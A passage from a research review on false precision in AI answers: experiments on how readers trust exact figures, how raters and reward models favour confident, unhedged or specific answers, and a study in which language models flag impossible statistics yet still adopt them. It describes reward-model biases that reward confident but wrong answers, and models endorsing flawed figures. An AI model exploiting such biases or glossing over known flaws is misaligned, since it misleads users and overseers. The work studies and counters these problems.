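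Participants trusted the AI more when it deleted the doubtful parts or made them vaguer than under the other designs, and they did not rate the answers as lower in quality. This is encouraging for anyone who wants models to be only as specific as their knowledge allows. But the vague text was also more accurate than the original, so participants who noticed errors in the original had a good reason to trust it less. The example changes a city as well as a year, so the experiment tests vagueness in general more than exact numbers.

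*Missing Pieces* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which trust and reliance diverged. The researchers gave a tool that recommended working hours and estimated earnings to 51 gig drivers for companies such as Uber and DoorDash. One version gave a single estimate for the week, and another gave one for each day. A third gave ranges from the 10th to the 90th percentile of earnings, and a fourth gave the same ranges with more cautious wording.

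Ranges increased trust, although the researchers had expected them to reduce it by making possible errors visible. Daily estimates and cautious wording made drivers more willing to rely on the tool even when they did not trust it much. A driver planning the week may find daily figures more useful, whether or not they are accurate. With only 51 drivers spread over four versions, the differences are uncertain. Unlike most chatbot users, the drivers could compare the estimates with what they earned, and both their trust and their willingness to rely on the tool depended on how accurate they found it.

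### Reactions to ranges and confidence percentages

The largest set of experiments on stated uncertainty also suggests that admitting it does little harm. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, ran 12 preregistered studies with 17,615 participants. In most of the studies, sports fans predicted results such as the total points in an American football game, then saw a forecast, usually from a statistical model. Some saw only a single best estimate, such as 45 points. Others were also told there was a 75 percent chance that the total would be between 30 and 60.

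In most of the studies, participants then chose whether to submit their own prediction or the model's, and earned a bonus for accuracy. This is a stricter measure of reliance than a trust questionnaire. In two studies they could instead revise their own number, and Gaertig and Simmons calculated how far they moved towards the advice:

$$W=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{advice}-\text{first estimate}}$$

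A $W$ of 0 means a person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Someone who first guesses that a town has 20,000 residents, reads the advice "48,317" and settles on 40,000 has a $W$ of about 0.71.

In 11 of the 12 studies, participants followed the advice more when it came with a range, although some of the differences were too small to rule out chance. The pattern held whether the ranges were meant to contain the true value 75 or 95 percent of the time, whether the advice was good or bad, and whether or not participants knew the adviser's record.

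Gaertig and Simmons's result seems to conflict with Yaniv and Foster's finding that most people preferred a narrow, wrong range to a wide, correct one. But Yaniv and Foster's participants had to choose between them, while Gaertig and Simmons always gave the same best guess and only added a range to it. People may dislike a wide range when it replaces a usable number but accept one that accompanies it. A chatbot could therefore write "roughly 48,000, but it could be anywhere from 25,000 to 70,000" without necessarily losing the reader's interest.

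The range also added numbers. A reader who sees "75 percent", "30" and "60" may conclude that somebody ran a careful statistical analysis. In these studies, the researchers did calculate the ranges from past results and other data. A chatbot can write the same sentence without any data or calculation. The experiments therefore support using real ranges to remedy false precision, but they also suggest that invented ranges could be persuasive.

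An answer can also state its confidence as a percentage, such as "87% confident". According to earlier research that Gaertig and Simmons review, people often assume that more confident advisers know more, and prefer overconfident ones at least when they cannot easily check accuracy. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* found that this depends on the reader. People who scored low on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong, took high confidence as a sign of expertise. Those who scored high tended to take it as a sign of incompetence, unless the situation suggested that the outcome was fairly certain.

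Readers also paid attention to whether an adviser's confidence varied from one prediction to the next. Advisers could appear more expert by lowering their average confidence if they also varied it more. A good forecaster's confidence should vary, because some events are easier to predict than others. An uncalibrated chatbot could also mislead readers this way. A mix of "62%", "87%" and "94%" might seem more thoughtful than "95%" each time, even if the numbers are unrelated to which answers are right.

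Designers can also display an uncertainty estimate that a separate method has calculated. Do and Geyer describe an earlier comparison of several such displays, including numerical scores and coloured highlights on parts of an answer. Users preferred and trusted a display that coloured every phrase according to how likely it was to be correct. Do and Geyer also cite an experiment in which first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced excessive reliance and helped users judge which answers were right, and another in which information about uncertainty lowered trust. The last two findings need not conflict, because lower trust is the right response to a doubtful answer. A display works well if it lowers trust in wrong answers but not in right ones, which an overall trust score can't measure.

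### Which conditions match a chatbot's reader

People mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, which makes them more like the amateur house buyers than the real-estate agents. Someone who has no idea how many people live in a town cannot tell that "48,317" is suspiciously exact for an answer produced without a census table. Chatbot users also usually see only one answer, as did participants in the experiments on repair times and house prices, where exactness still had an effect. A doctor reading a drug dose or an accountant reading a tax figure is more like the agents, although a plausible explanation beside the figure might persuade them too.

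Whether readers trust chatbots probably matters more than whether they know a machine wrote the answer. The DVD experiment tested a program that averaged prices, and the five studies of AI recommendations found that exact figures can make a machine's recommendations more convincing. But if a user has repeatedly caught a chatbot inventing figures, the experiments in which people doubted the speaker's knowledge are the better guide, and extra digits should have little effect. New users and people who have never checked an answer have less reason for such doubts.

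The gig drivers saw their actual earnings within days, but a chatbot user who puts a wrong population into a business plan may never find out. The experiments in which participants judged a number once, without learning the truth, are therefore more relevant to numbers that users can't verify. Most of those experiments concern durations and prices, though, and the effect might be smaller or larger for a population, a date or a growth rate.

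Many of these experiments also did not test the wording that an honest chatbot would use, such as "about 50,000", which marks the number as an estimate. Participants typically saw either an exact number or a round one without "about". A closer test would show readers the same reply with "48,317", "48,000" or "about 50,000", and then ask separately how sure the chatbot seems, how far off the figure might be, and whether they would use it. Comparing the first two versions would isolate the effect of the exact digits, and comparing the last two would show how much readers' trust falls when the chatbot says that the figure is an estimate.

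## Experiments on raters and reward models: is specificity itself preferred?

Raters may not react to exact numbers as ordinary readers do. Researchers have tested how raters and reward models respond to a confident tone, stated confidence, hedges, jargon and vagueness. Only a few of these tests include exact numbers, and those mix them with other kinds of detail.

### Raters miss more errors in assertive answers

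Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, first asked which faults lower an answer's score. One group of paid raters checked 900 texts, mostly news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides by language models, for ten kinds of error. Another group rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Declining to give a town's population may therefore lower a chatbot's score more than inventing a figure.

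They then varied the tone, using hidden instructions to ask five language models to answer either cautiously and uncertainly or authoritatively and persuasively. They also used instructions to ask for simple or complex language. Separate groups of raters scored the quality of the 1,500 answers, marked errors, and judged how assertive and complex each answer was, producing 7,200 annotations in total. Because a change of tone could also change how many mistakes the models made, the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

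Raters found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and they missed more in assertive answers. They also thought the cautious answers had more errors than answers written without any instruction about tone, although the researchers found fewer errors in the cautious ones. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

Assertiveness correlated with the quality score (0.68). Hosking and colleagues point out that this doesn't show which causes which, because raters may also perceive good answers as more assertive.

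The experiment varied the tone of the answers rather than the numbers in them. A model told to write as if it were very knowledgeable might also give more exact figures, but the researchers did not measure that. Technical language had a different effect from assertive language. Complex answers tended to get higher quality scores (a correlation of 0.53). Raters reported about as many factual errors in them as in simple answers, though the researchers themselves found fewer errors in the complex ones. This fits Eriksson's experiment, in which a meaningless equation raised ratings of research quality. Technical material may make an answer look better without making readers overlook its mistakes.

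### What raters' recorded choices show

Developers keep large collections of answers that raters chose or rejected, and researchers can search them for patterns. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compares how often expressions of certainty and doubt appear in each group. Raters did not favour expressions of certainty, which were slightly more common in the rejected answers, but they tended to reject answers containing hedges.

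A reward model in the same study showed a similar pattern. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and statements with expressions of certainty 0.82. Hedged statements had negative scores, as Ulmer and colleagues note in their review. "The town has 48,317 residents" and "the town has 50,000 residents" are both plain statements, while "I think it has about 50,000" is hedged. A bias against hedging could therefore make an openly approximate answer score lower than an exact one, but it wouldn't explain a preference for extra digits.

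Raters also seem to like detail. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (2025), language models described the kind of person who would prefer each answer. For BeaverTails, a public collection of rated answers, the descriptions used words such as "meticulous" for chosen answers and "concise" and "to-the-point" for rejected ones. However, detail is not the same as fine granularity, and the paper treats the pattern as a preference for length.

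In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) searched preference data without deciding beforehand what to look for. Their method found features that predicted people's choices and described them in words. Reddit users preferred jokes and informality, while raters in two other datasets disliked them. Users of LMArena, a website where visitors vote between two answers, tended to vote against refusals. The findings they emphasise concern style and refusals, not numbers, but these findings suggest that a preference for exact numbers, if it exists, could be strong in one dataset and absent in another.

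### Claims that raters cannot check

Raters who cannot check a figure may still have to choose between two answers. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes comparisons that the chip company Nvidia commissioned from Scale AI, a firm that supplies raters. Three to five raters scored each answer in a pair for correctness, helpfulness and three other qualities, then chose a winner and wrote down their reasons. They could not declare a tie, and they could mark both answers as invalid only when both were so bad that picking a winner was pointless.

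Some raters skipped tasks that they could not judge effectively, which would be sensible if they had to compare two population figures they could not check. But fewer than 10 percent of the pairs had fewer than three usable judgments, which suggests that raters usually gave a verdict.

When two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 percent of cases. Many of these preferences probably reflect real differences too small to show on a five-point scale, but a few extra digits could also decide a close comparison.

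Agreement between raters was moderate at first, at 0.489 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wang, Bukharin and their colleagues kept the three closest judgments for each pair, then removed pairs where those three still differed widely or where there was no clear winner. Agreement rose to 0.878, as expected after removing disagreements. This filtering reduces random mistakes but doesn't catch mistakes that raters share. If every rater prefers an answer because it contains a figure like "48,317", the comparison passes the filter and becomes training data.

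Clear instructions may not be enough either. Hosking and colleagues told raters to judge facts in absolute terms, whatever the user had asked. As an attention check, they sometimes showed an answer to a different request, and raters scored it lower than the alternative more than 97 percent of the time. But raters also reported more factual errors in these answers, even though answering the wrong request doesn't make a statement false. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form an overall impression first, which then influences how they judge each fault.

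Developers can give model judges stricter rules. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) includes a principle that requires the judge to rank any answer with an invented detail below an answer without one, and to treat "implausible or unsupported specifics as hallucinations". A judge without a census table to check would still struggle to apply this to a plausible population figure like "48,317". The same principle allows minor imprecision only if no better answer is available, so a judge that treated rounding as imprecision could mark down an honest "about 31,000".

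### Confidence scores added at random

Of the kinds of unsupported numbers, researchers have tested stated confidence most directly on reward models. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used answer pairs from RewardBench, a standard test in which a reward model should score a "chosen" answer above a "rejected" one. The researchers added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the answers and explained the scale in an instruction. They drew high confidence scores at random from 7 to 10 and low ones from 0 to 3. The table shows the four versions of the test.

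| Version | Answers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Chosen against rejected, no confidence scores | Reward models mostly preferred the chosen answer |
| Confidence reversed | Chosen with a low score against rejected with a high score | They preferred the rejected answer much more often than before |
| Chosen with confidence | The same chosen answer with a high and a low score | They preferred the high score |
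| Rejected with confidence | The same rejected answer with a high and a low score | They preferred the high score |

The last version is the clearest evidence of bias. The two answers were identical and the confidence scores were random, so the scores contained no information about quality. The reward models still consistently favoured the answer with the higher score, even when that answer should have lost.

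Rejected answers are not always wrong, however. According to *HelpSteer2-Preference*, some RewardBench comparisons pair a good answer with a great one, and others pair a refusal with an answer to an unsafe request. High confidence in a good answer is not a fault just because a better one exists. The mathematics and programming problems are a stricter test because their rejected answers are incorrect.

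The experiment also varied the size of a number but not its precision, since "Confidence: 9" is no more precise than "Confidence: 2". The result shows that these reward models favour high stated confidence, but not whether they would prefer "87% confident" to "about 90% confident", or either one to no percentage at all.

Leng and colleagues found a matching pattern in language models. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, two models mostly gave high confidence scores after feedback training, whereas their earlier versions gave a wider range of scores.

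They proposed two remedies. Calibrated reward modelling (PPO-M) retrains the reward model on each chosen answer $y_c$ and each rejected answer $y_r$, both with a high confidence score $h$ and with a low one $l$. For each pair, training minimises

$$-\log\sigma\left(R(y_c,h)-R(y_c,l)\right)-\log\sigma\left(R(y_r,l)-R(y_r,h)\right),$$

where $R$ is the reward and $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. The reward model learns to give chosen answers more reward for high confidence and rejected answers more reward for low confidence.

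Calibrated reward calculation (PPO-C) leaves the reward model unchanged. It removes the confidence score from an answer, has the reward model score the rest, and compares that reward $\hat r$ with a running average $\bar r$ of recent rewards. It then calculates the final reward from the stated confidence $s$, on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$r=\hat r+2(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5)$$

If the running average is 0.4, a reward of 1.0 becomes 1.48 when the model states 90 percent confidence and 0.64 when it states 20 percent. A reward of −0.2 becomes −0.68 at 90 percent and 0.16 at 20 percent. The model therefore gets a higher reward by stating high confidence in answers that the reward model scores above the running average and low confidence in those it scores below.

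Leng and colleagues tested both remedies on two small open models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, using six question sets. Ordinary feedback training generally raised accuracy but made calibration worse. Both remedies produced lower calibration error than ordinary feedback training, with similar or higher accuracy. On school mathematics problems, PPO-M lowered the calibration error of Llama3-8B by 6.44 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points.

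Neither remedy checks whether an answer is true, because PPO-M relies on the recorded choices to identify good answers and PPO-C relies on the reward model. If raters prefer an answer with "48,317 residents" and the reward model scores it highly, both remedies would teach the language model to be confident about that figure. PPO-C also requires removing the confidence score before the answer is scored. That is possible with "Confidence: 9" but not with "48,317", because the number is itself the answer.

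### Reward models that like vague answers

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models preferred vague answers more than people did, which seems to contradict the idea that reward models favour specificity. This would be strong evidence against a preference for false precision if the vague answers were ones like "about 50,000".

GPT-4o wrote answers to 100 questions about research on language processing. It then rewrote each answer into a vague version that covered more topics with little detail on any. Finally, it rewrote the vague version into a concrete one of about the same length that explored the most relevant topic in more depth. The reward models compared the vague and concrete versions. Both were rewrites, so any side effects of rewriting should affect them about equally.

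Four reward models preferred the vague version about 61 percent of the time on average, and they disagreed with the human majority on more than half the pairs. With only 100 questions, 61 percent is barely distinguishable from an even split, so the disagreement with people is the more convincing result. Three of the researchers served as the human judges because the questions needed specialist knowledge. Knowing what the study was about may have made them less tolerant of vague answers.

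The vagueness result is not evidence about rounding, because "vague" here means broad and shallow. In one of the paper's examples, the vague answer states that exercise "helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health", while the concrete answer explains how exercise affects visceral fat and inflammation. Neither answer contains a number. An answer can also be broad, shallow and falsely precise at once, for instance if it lists a town's 48,317 residents, 12 schools and average age of 41.6 without explaining any of them.

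Layout may also explain some of the preference. The longest vague answer that Bharadwaj and colleagues print uses a series of labelled headings, while the concrete answer is ordinary prose. In a separate test, the models preferred structured answers 89.5 percent of the time.

Two of their other tests are more relevant to unsupported numbers. Reward models preferred longer answers 60.1 percent of the time, compared with 33.7 percent for people. In the example for that test, the long answer recommends exercise "for at least 30 minutes daily", while the short one gives no such figure. A preference for length can therefore favour answers with added figures, even if exactness itself isn't preferred. Reward models also chose answers full of jargon 47.5 percent of the time, compared with 20.9 percent for people. This tolerance of technical wording might also help an answer that includes a "weighted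 risk score", though the reward models still chose the plainer answer slightly more often.

Across the whole study, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices. Part of the cause may be the training data, in which raters had chosen the answer with jargon 54.4 percent of the time when only one of the two contained it. A reward model can amplify a slight imbalance like that.

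Bharadwaj and colleagues added training examples that paired the chosen answer with a vague version of a rejected answer, and marked the vague version as worse. The reward models' preference for vague answers fell by about 30 percentage points, and their disagreement with people fell by about 23. Developers could use the same method against false precision if they had suitable pairs of answers.

### Benchmarks that include figures

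*OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) tests model judges for "concreteness bias", which it defines as giving more credibility to answers with specific details, including numerical values, cited authorities and complex terms. *BiasScope* (2026) reports a "specificity bias" in a small model judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, but also reports that this judge favoured concise, clear answers even when they gave less detail.

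Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, measured concreteness bias in 18 judges, seven of them reward models. They took 500 pairs of answers for which people had recorded a preference. A language model removed specifics from the preferred answer and added them to the other. A stronger model then compared the rewritten answers, and the researchers kept the 362 pairs in which it still chose the answer people had preferred. They measured how often a judge's correct choice became wrong after the rewriting.

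Their illustration contains both false precision and spurious quantification. The right answer is that 0.9 is greater than 0.11. The wrong answer adds a zero to each number, giving 0.110 and 0.90, and states that 0.110 is greater by 0.20. The extra zeros add no information, and 0.90 is actually greater by 0.79.

The table shows how often eight of the judges switched from a correct choice to a wrong one. It also includes results from a similar test that made the worse answer more assertive.

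| Judge | Kind | Specifics added | Assertive wording added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General model | 1.7% | 5.9% |
| Kimi K2 | General model | 1.4% | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General model | 10.0% | 11.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | General model | 45.5% | 35.3% |
| Auto-J-13B | Trained to write judgments | 75.1% | 45.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Reward model | 7.8% | 7.0% |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | Reward model | 26.8% | 28.1% |
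| Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2 | Reward model | 38.2% | 20.6% |

Added specifics caused some reward models to misjudge more than a quarter of the cases they had previously judged correctly, but had little effect on the best general models. Zhou and colleagues attribute the better results of the Skywork-Reward-V2 models to larger and cleaner preference datasets. These results suggest that learning from raters does not inevitably produce a preference for specifics.

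Low rates in the table may not reflect bias. Rewriting changes answers in other ways, and some wrong choices become right. Across all the biases tested, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 1,087 choices from right to wrong and only 118 from wrong to right, a clear shift toward wrong choices. For the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, the numbers were 288 and 243, a difference that could be due to chance.

High rates are also hard to attribute to numbers, because the rewriting could add technical terms and other details along with the figures. One answer in each pair was also better from the start, so a judge that used digits only to break ties between equally bad answers would do well on this test. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) pairs plain correct answers with wrong ones that contain either invented citations or equations and step headings. A judge that picks the wrong answer may do so because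 of these additions or because it cannot identify the correct answer.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) avoided this difficulty by comparing wrong answers with and without a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure". Every reward model scored the unhedged version significantly higher. When the correct answer contained the hedge, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6 percent on average. This is good evidence that reward models penalise doubt even when it is appropriate. The same design would work for exact numbers, comparing wrong answers with and without extra digits.

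*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a method for breaking a reward model's internal activity into recognisable features. One of the features it lists as matching human preferences responds to mathematical reasoning and numerical calculation. This hints that reward models might favour specific figures, but the feature responds mostly to mathematics problems, where users want a calculation, so it may have nothing to do with invented figures elsewhere.

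A September 2026 test suggests that superficial cues still mislead many publicly available reward models. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on three benchmarks. On average, the models chose the better answer 67.0 percent of the time on Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, but only 32.8 percent of the time on a set of user votes selected because style conflicted with the preferred answer.

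Liu and colleagues then corrected the reward models without retraining them. In these models, the reward is $w\cdot h+b$, where $h$ is a list of numbers representing the answer, $w$ contains the weight of each number, and $b$ is a constant. If $C$ is the direction in which $h$ changes as answers become, say, more confident, the correction is essentially

$$w'=w-\lambda\,\frac{w\cdot C}{C\cdot C}\,C.$$

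At $\lambda=1$, moving along $C$ no longer changes the reward. Combining several such corrections raised the two averages to 73.9 and 50.8 percent. Liu and colleagues corrected for length, verbosity, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emoji, but not for numerical exactness. Fully correcting for exactness would also remove the advantage that exact figures deserve when they are right.

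### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares wrong answers that differ only in their digits. The test outlined for readers would also work for raters and reward models, which could score "48,317", "48,000" and "about 48,000" as answers for the population of a town of 31,000 people. Because 48,317 is further from the truth than 48,000, half the comparisons could replace it with 47,683, which is closer by the same amount.

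Testing judges on pairs of correct numbers, such as 31,042 and 31,000, would show whether they reward exactness only when it is justified. A test for spurious quantification could compare "a risk score of 7.4 out of 10" with "a fairly high risk" when no analysis supports either.

Raters would have to judge some pairs with a search engine and some without, because the theory predicts that checking weakens the preference. Even a 55 percent preference for the exact answer had a large effect in the earlier worked example, and detecting it four times out of five takes about 780 independent comparisons. With only 100 questions, the vagueness test would usually miss it.

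Reward models are much faster to test than raters because a computer can score thousands of pairs quickly. If reward models preferred the extra digits but raters didn't, the problem would be in how the reward models learn, and better training pairs could correct it. If both preferred them, developers would also have to change how they collect judgments.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes a plan for a related experiment on invented sources. It uses questions that have no answer, so any citation a model gives must be fabricated. Similarly, any population figure a model gave for a fictional town would be invented. The plan also includes a preference model trained only on the surface features of citations, not on whether the sources exist, to test whether it favours the answers models give after their later training. A similar preference model could be trained only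 on the format of numbers, such as how many digits they have and whether a word like "about" precedes them.

Existing data could provide a preliminary answer. The raters for *HelpSteer2-Preference* explained each choice in writing, so researchers could look for pairs in which a rater praised exact figures and check whether those figures were right. The explanations would include only the reasons that raters were aware of and chose to mention. A rater swayed by the extra digits might just write that the answer seemed more knowledgeable.

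## An experiment on models given impossible statistics

Language models also read numbers when they summarise reports, compare sources or grade other models' answers. If they give as much weight to a falsely precise figure as to a real measurement, an invented number can influence people who never see it. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested whether models do this by giving them statistics that the researchers considered impossible.

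### Four sources in a work chat

The model acts as an assistant in a workplace chat. In the venture-capital version, an investment team wants to know the customer retention rate of Aurex, a fictional company. The assistant reads estimates from a senior partner, a bank, one of Aurex's customers and the team's own analyst. The partner then asks the assistant for its best estimate, which must be a single number.

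The main comparisons use threads in which the analyst disagrees with everyone else. For example, the analyst reports 75 percent while the partner says 45, the bank 48 and the customer 45, so the other three average 46. Pradhan and Goley measure reliance on the analyst with an index:

$$I=\frac{e-c}{a-c}$$

Here $e$ is the model's estimate, $c$ is the average of the other three sources, and $a$ is the analyst's figure. An estimate of 46 percent gives an index of 0, 75 percent gives 1, and 60 percent gives about 0.48.

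The analyst's message comes in six versions, all with the same headline figure.

| Version | What supports the 75 percent |
|---|---|
| Bare claim | Only a mention of the analyst's "churn model", which predicts which customers leave |
| Sound method | 18 months of sales records, 2,400 accounts, a correction for multiple comparisons |
| Sound method, valid statistics | The same, with a 95% interval of 72 to 78% |
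| Sound method, impossible statistics | The same, with a 95% interval of 74.97 to 75.03% and a p-value of 0.0000001 |
| Unsuitable method | Real statistical terms that do not fit the task |
| Unsuitable method, with statistics | The same, with a measure of fit ($R^2=0.89$) |

The question in the marketing version is how much revenue a campaign earned per dollar of advertising. In the public-health version, it is what share of a county's residents have a fictional infection. Pradhan and Goley also varied which sources agreed with one another, whether the thread revealed a conflict of interest, and whether it stressed the partner's rank. This gave 2,304 combinations in each domain, and they sampled 20 replies to each.

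The experiment used Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, and two open models, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B Think. All six reasoned in writing before giving an estimate.

### How impossible the statistics are

The venture-capital interval is the clearest case. If 75 percent of 2,400 accounts stay, the standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves such a percentage, is

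$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75\times0.25}{2400}}\approx0.0088,$$

or 0.88 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 73.3 to 76.7 percent. The analyst's interval extends only 0.03 points either way, which makes it about 58 times too narrow. An interval that narrow would require

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\times0.75\times0.25}{0.0003^2}\approx8{,}000{,}000$$

accounts. A reader can also spot the problem without the formula. One account in 2,400 is about 0.04 percentage points, so losing one more customer would lower the rate to 74.96 percent, already outside the interval.

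The valid interval of 72 to 78 percent is wider than the formula gives, which is acceptable because the analyst mentions correcting for multiple comparisons, and that correction widens intervals.

In the marketing case, the analyst reports a supposedly impossible p-value of 0.00003. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if the campaign had no effect. The analyst compared 14 advertising regions, some with the campaign and some without. If seven regions had the campaign, there were $\binom{14}{7}=3{,}432$ ways to choose them. A permutation test calculates the result for every possible choice and finds the share that match or beat the observed one. The actual choice is always one of these, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/3,432, or about 0.00029.

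However, the message doesn't say that the analyst used a permutation test or split the regions evenly, and other tests have no such minimum p-value. The message also gives a return of 4.2 dollars per dollar spent, with a 95% interval of 3.1 to 5.3. With those figures, an ordinary t-test on 14 regions against a break-even return of 1 gives a p-value of about 0.00004. That is close to the "impossible" 0.00003 and far from the 0.006 in the valid version. A model that accepted 0.00003 may therefore have interpreted the message reasonably.

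The public-health analyst claims a correlation of 0.97 between wastewater and clinical data, where the valid version has 0.71. Errors in two measurements limit how closely they can correlate, and Pradhan and Goley put the ceiling for such data at about 0.75. But they also put the highest published correlation at about 0.87, so the ceiling can't be a strict limit, and 0.97 is very implausible rather than impossible. Only the venture-capital interval can be shown to be impossible from the numbers in the message alone.

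### How much the models relied on the analyst

When the analyst disagreed with the other sources, describing a sound method with valid statistics raised the index by an average of 0.445 over the bare claim. On the venture-capital scale, that would be about 13 percentage points of customer retention. The effect ranged from 0.236 for Qwen to 0.671 for OLMo. Revealing a conflict of interest changed the index by 0.018, and stressing the partner's rank had essentially no effect.

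Impossible statistics had about 74 percent of the influence of valid ones. For the three Claude models and Qwen, the index with impossible statistics was within 0.03 of the index with valid ones, with or without written reasoning. These results are consistent if the 74 percent refers to the influence that statistics add to a description of the method, because the description alone already makes the analyst much more persuasive.

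The domains differ on a second measure. Pradhan and Goley calculated how far the model's estimate moved when each source switched between a high and a low figure, then took the analyst's share of the total movement. If a model weighted the four sources equally, the analyst's share would be 25 percent. The table shows each model's result in venture capital and the averages for the other two domains.

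| Model or domain | Bare claim | Sound method only | With valid statistics | With impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 21% | 35% | 48% | 43% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 24% | 44% | 66% | 44% |
| Opus 4.5 | 29% | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25% | 45% | 62% | 46% |
| Qwen3 32B | 20% | 33% | 44% | 40% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 17% | 35% | 65% | 51% |
| Marketing, average | 39% | 64% | 77% | 79% |
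| Public health, average | 37% | 65% | 74% | 79% |

In marketing and public health, the analyst influenced the models slightly more with impossible statistics than with valid ones. A lower p-value and a higher correlation normally mean stronger evidence, so a model that did not recognise the limits of these statistics would respond this way.

In venture capital, every model discounted the impossible interval to some extent. Sonnet, Opus and GPT-5.4 gave the analyst almost exactly the same weight as when the message described the method without any statistics, so the false precision neither helped nor hurt the analyst. Haiku, Qwen and OLMo gave the analyst more weight than they did without statistics. The claim that models treat valid and impossible statistics alike is therefore too strong for this flaw, the only one that a reader can confirm from the message.

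Asking for a number might have encouraged the models to copy the analyst's figure. In a separate test, Pradhan and Goley asked the models only to name the source they trusted least. In venture capital, when the interval was impossible, Opus named the analyst 31 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 18 percent of the time. Neither named the analyst when the interval was valid. Haiku never named the analyst with either kind of interval. This again shows that some models detected the impossible interval and trusted the analyst somewhat less.

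### Finding the flaw and accepting the figure

Pradhan and Goley also showed each message to the models on its own and asked them to review it for statistical problems. The models usually identified the impossible interval. Opus calculated that it should run from about 73.3 to 76.7 percent and said the stated interval was roughly 50 times too narrow. Sonnet underestimated the factor at about 30 but reached the right conclusion. The models rarely identified the problem with the marketing p-value, even in isolation.

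All six models also criticised every valid message. A model that criticises every message will sometimes identify a real flaw, so Pradhan and Goley counted only replies that named the specific flaw. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified the replies, and one of the researchers agreed with 95 of 100 classifications.

In the work chat, models seldom questioned the impossible statistics, and when they did, they often still endorsed the analyst. In one reply, Opus called the interval "extraordinarily narrow", then described the analyst's figure as "most methodologically rigorous" and adopted it in full. OLMo suspected an error or selective analysis but used the figure because the user had provided it. In a public-health reply, Opus warned that the correlation of 0.97 might be misleading, then cited it as a reason to trust the analyst.

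These replies show that models can spot a problem and ignore it, but the evidence on how often they do so is less reliable. Haiku labelled whether the written reasoning questioned the analyst, and its labels agreed only moderately with a researcher's. In a sample of 100, Haiku found 21 cases and the researcher found 24, but they agreed on only 13. GPT-5.4's reasoning was not available, so these results cover only the other five models.

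The comparison with isolated messages also changes two things at once. The isolated message has no competing sources around it, and the model is explicitly asked to look for errors. People would probably find more errors under those conditions too. To separate these changes, Pradhan and Goley kept the work chat and asked the models to check it.

### Asking models to check

They tried three additions to the assistant's instructions. The first told it to think carefully and evaluate every source critically. The second told it to verify that each source's statistics were consistent. The third was a checklist of the kinds of flaw in the experiment:

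- whether the interval or p-value fits the sample size;
- whether a correlation exceeds what the measurements allow;
- whether the method suits the study.

The checklist also included an instruction to give less weight to any source that failed, however authoritative it sounded. All three additions made models more distrustful in general, but not much better at telling valid statistics from impossible ones. A user who adds "check the numbers" to a request may therefore get a more cautious answer that also undervalues good evidence.

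Some of the distrust of the valid statistics may have been justified. The t-test shows that, under at least one ordinary reading, the p-value of 0.006 in the valid marketing message is inconsistent with the interval in the same message. A better test of the checklist would use valid messages in which all the numbers agree.

Pradhan and Goley suggest training models on examples in which some premises are false and the model has to verify them. A calculator program would be a more direct remedy for the impossible interval. It could compute the expected interval from the 75 percent and the 2,400 accounts, then warn the model that the stated one is 58 times too narrow. It could not check the p-value without knowing which test the analyst used, or check the correlation against its limit without outside knowledge about the measurements.

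### What the models represent internally

Pradhan and Goley examined the internal activity of Qwen and OLMo to see whether the models detected the flaws at all. In this test, called a probe, they looked for a pattern that separated two kinds of message in one domain, then checked whether it also separated them in another.

A pattern that separated sound methods from unsuitable ones carried over well, with average AUCs of 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo. A pattern that separated valid statistics from impossible ones barely carried over, with AUCs of 0.51 and 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. The models seem to represent whether an analysis sounds appropriate, but they don't seem to have a general representation of whether its statistics are valid.

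A model could detect a narrow interval, a low p-value and a high correlation in different ways, so a single internal signal for all three was perhaps too much to expect. Within venture capital, a probe separated valid from impossible intervals almost perfectly in OLMo (AUC 0.995). OLMo may have represented the intervals as impossible, or the probe may only have picked up the difference between numbers like 74.97 and 72.

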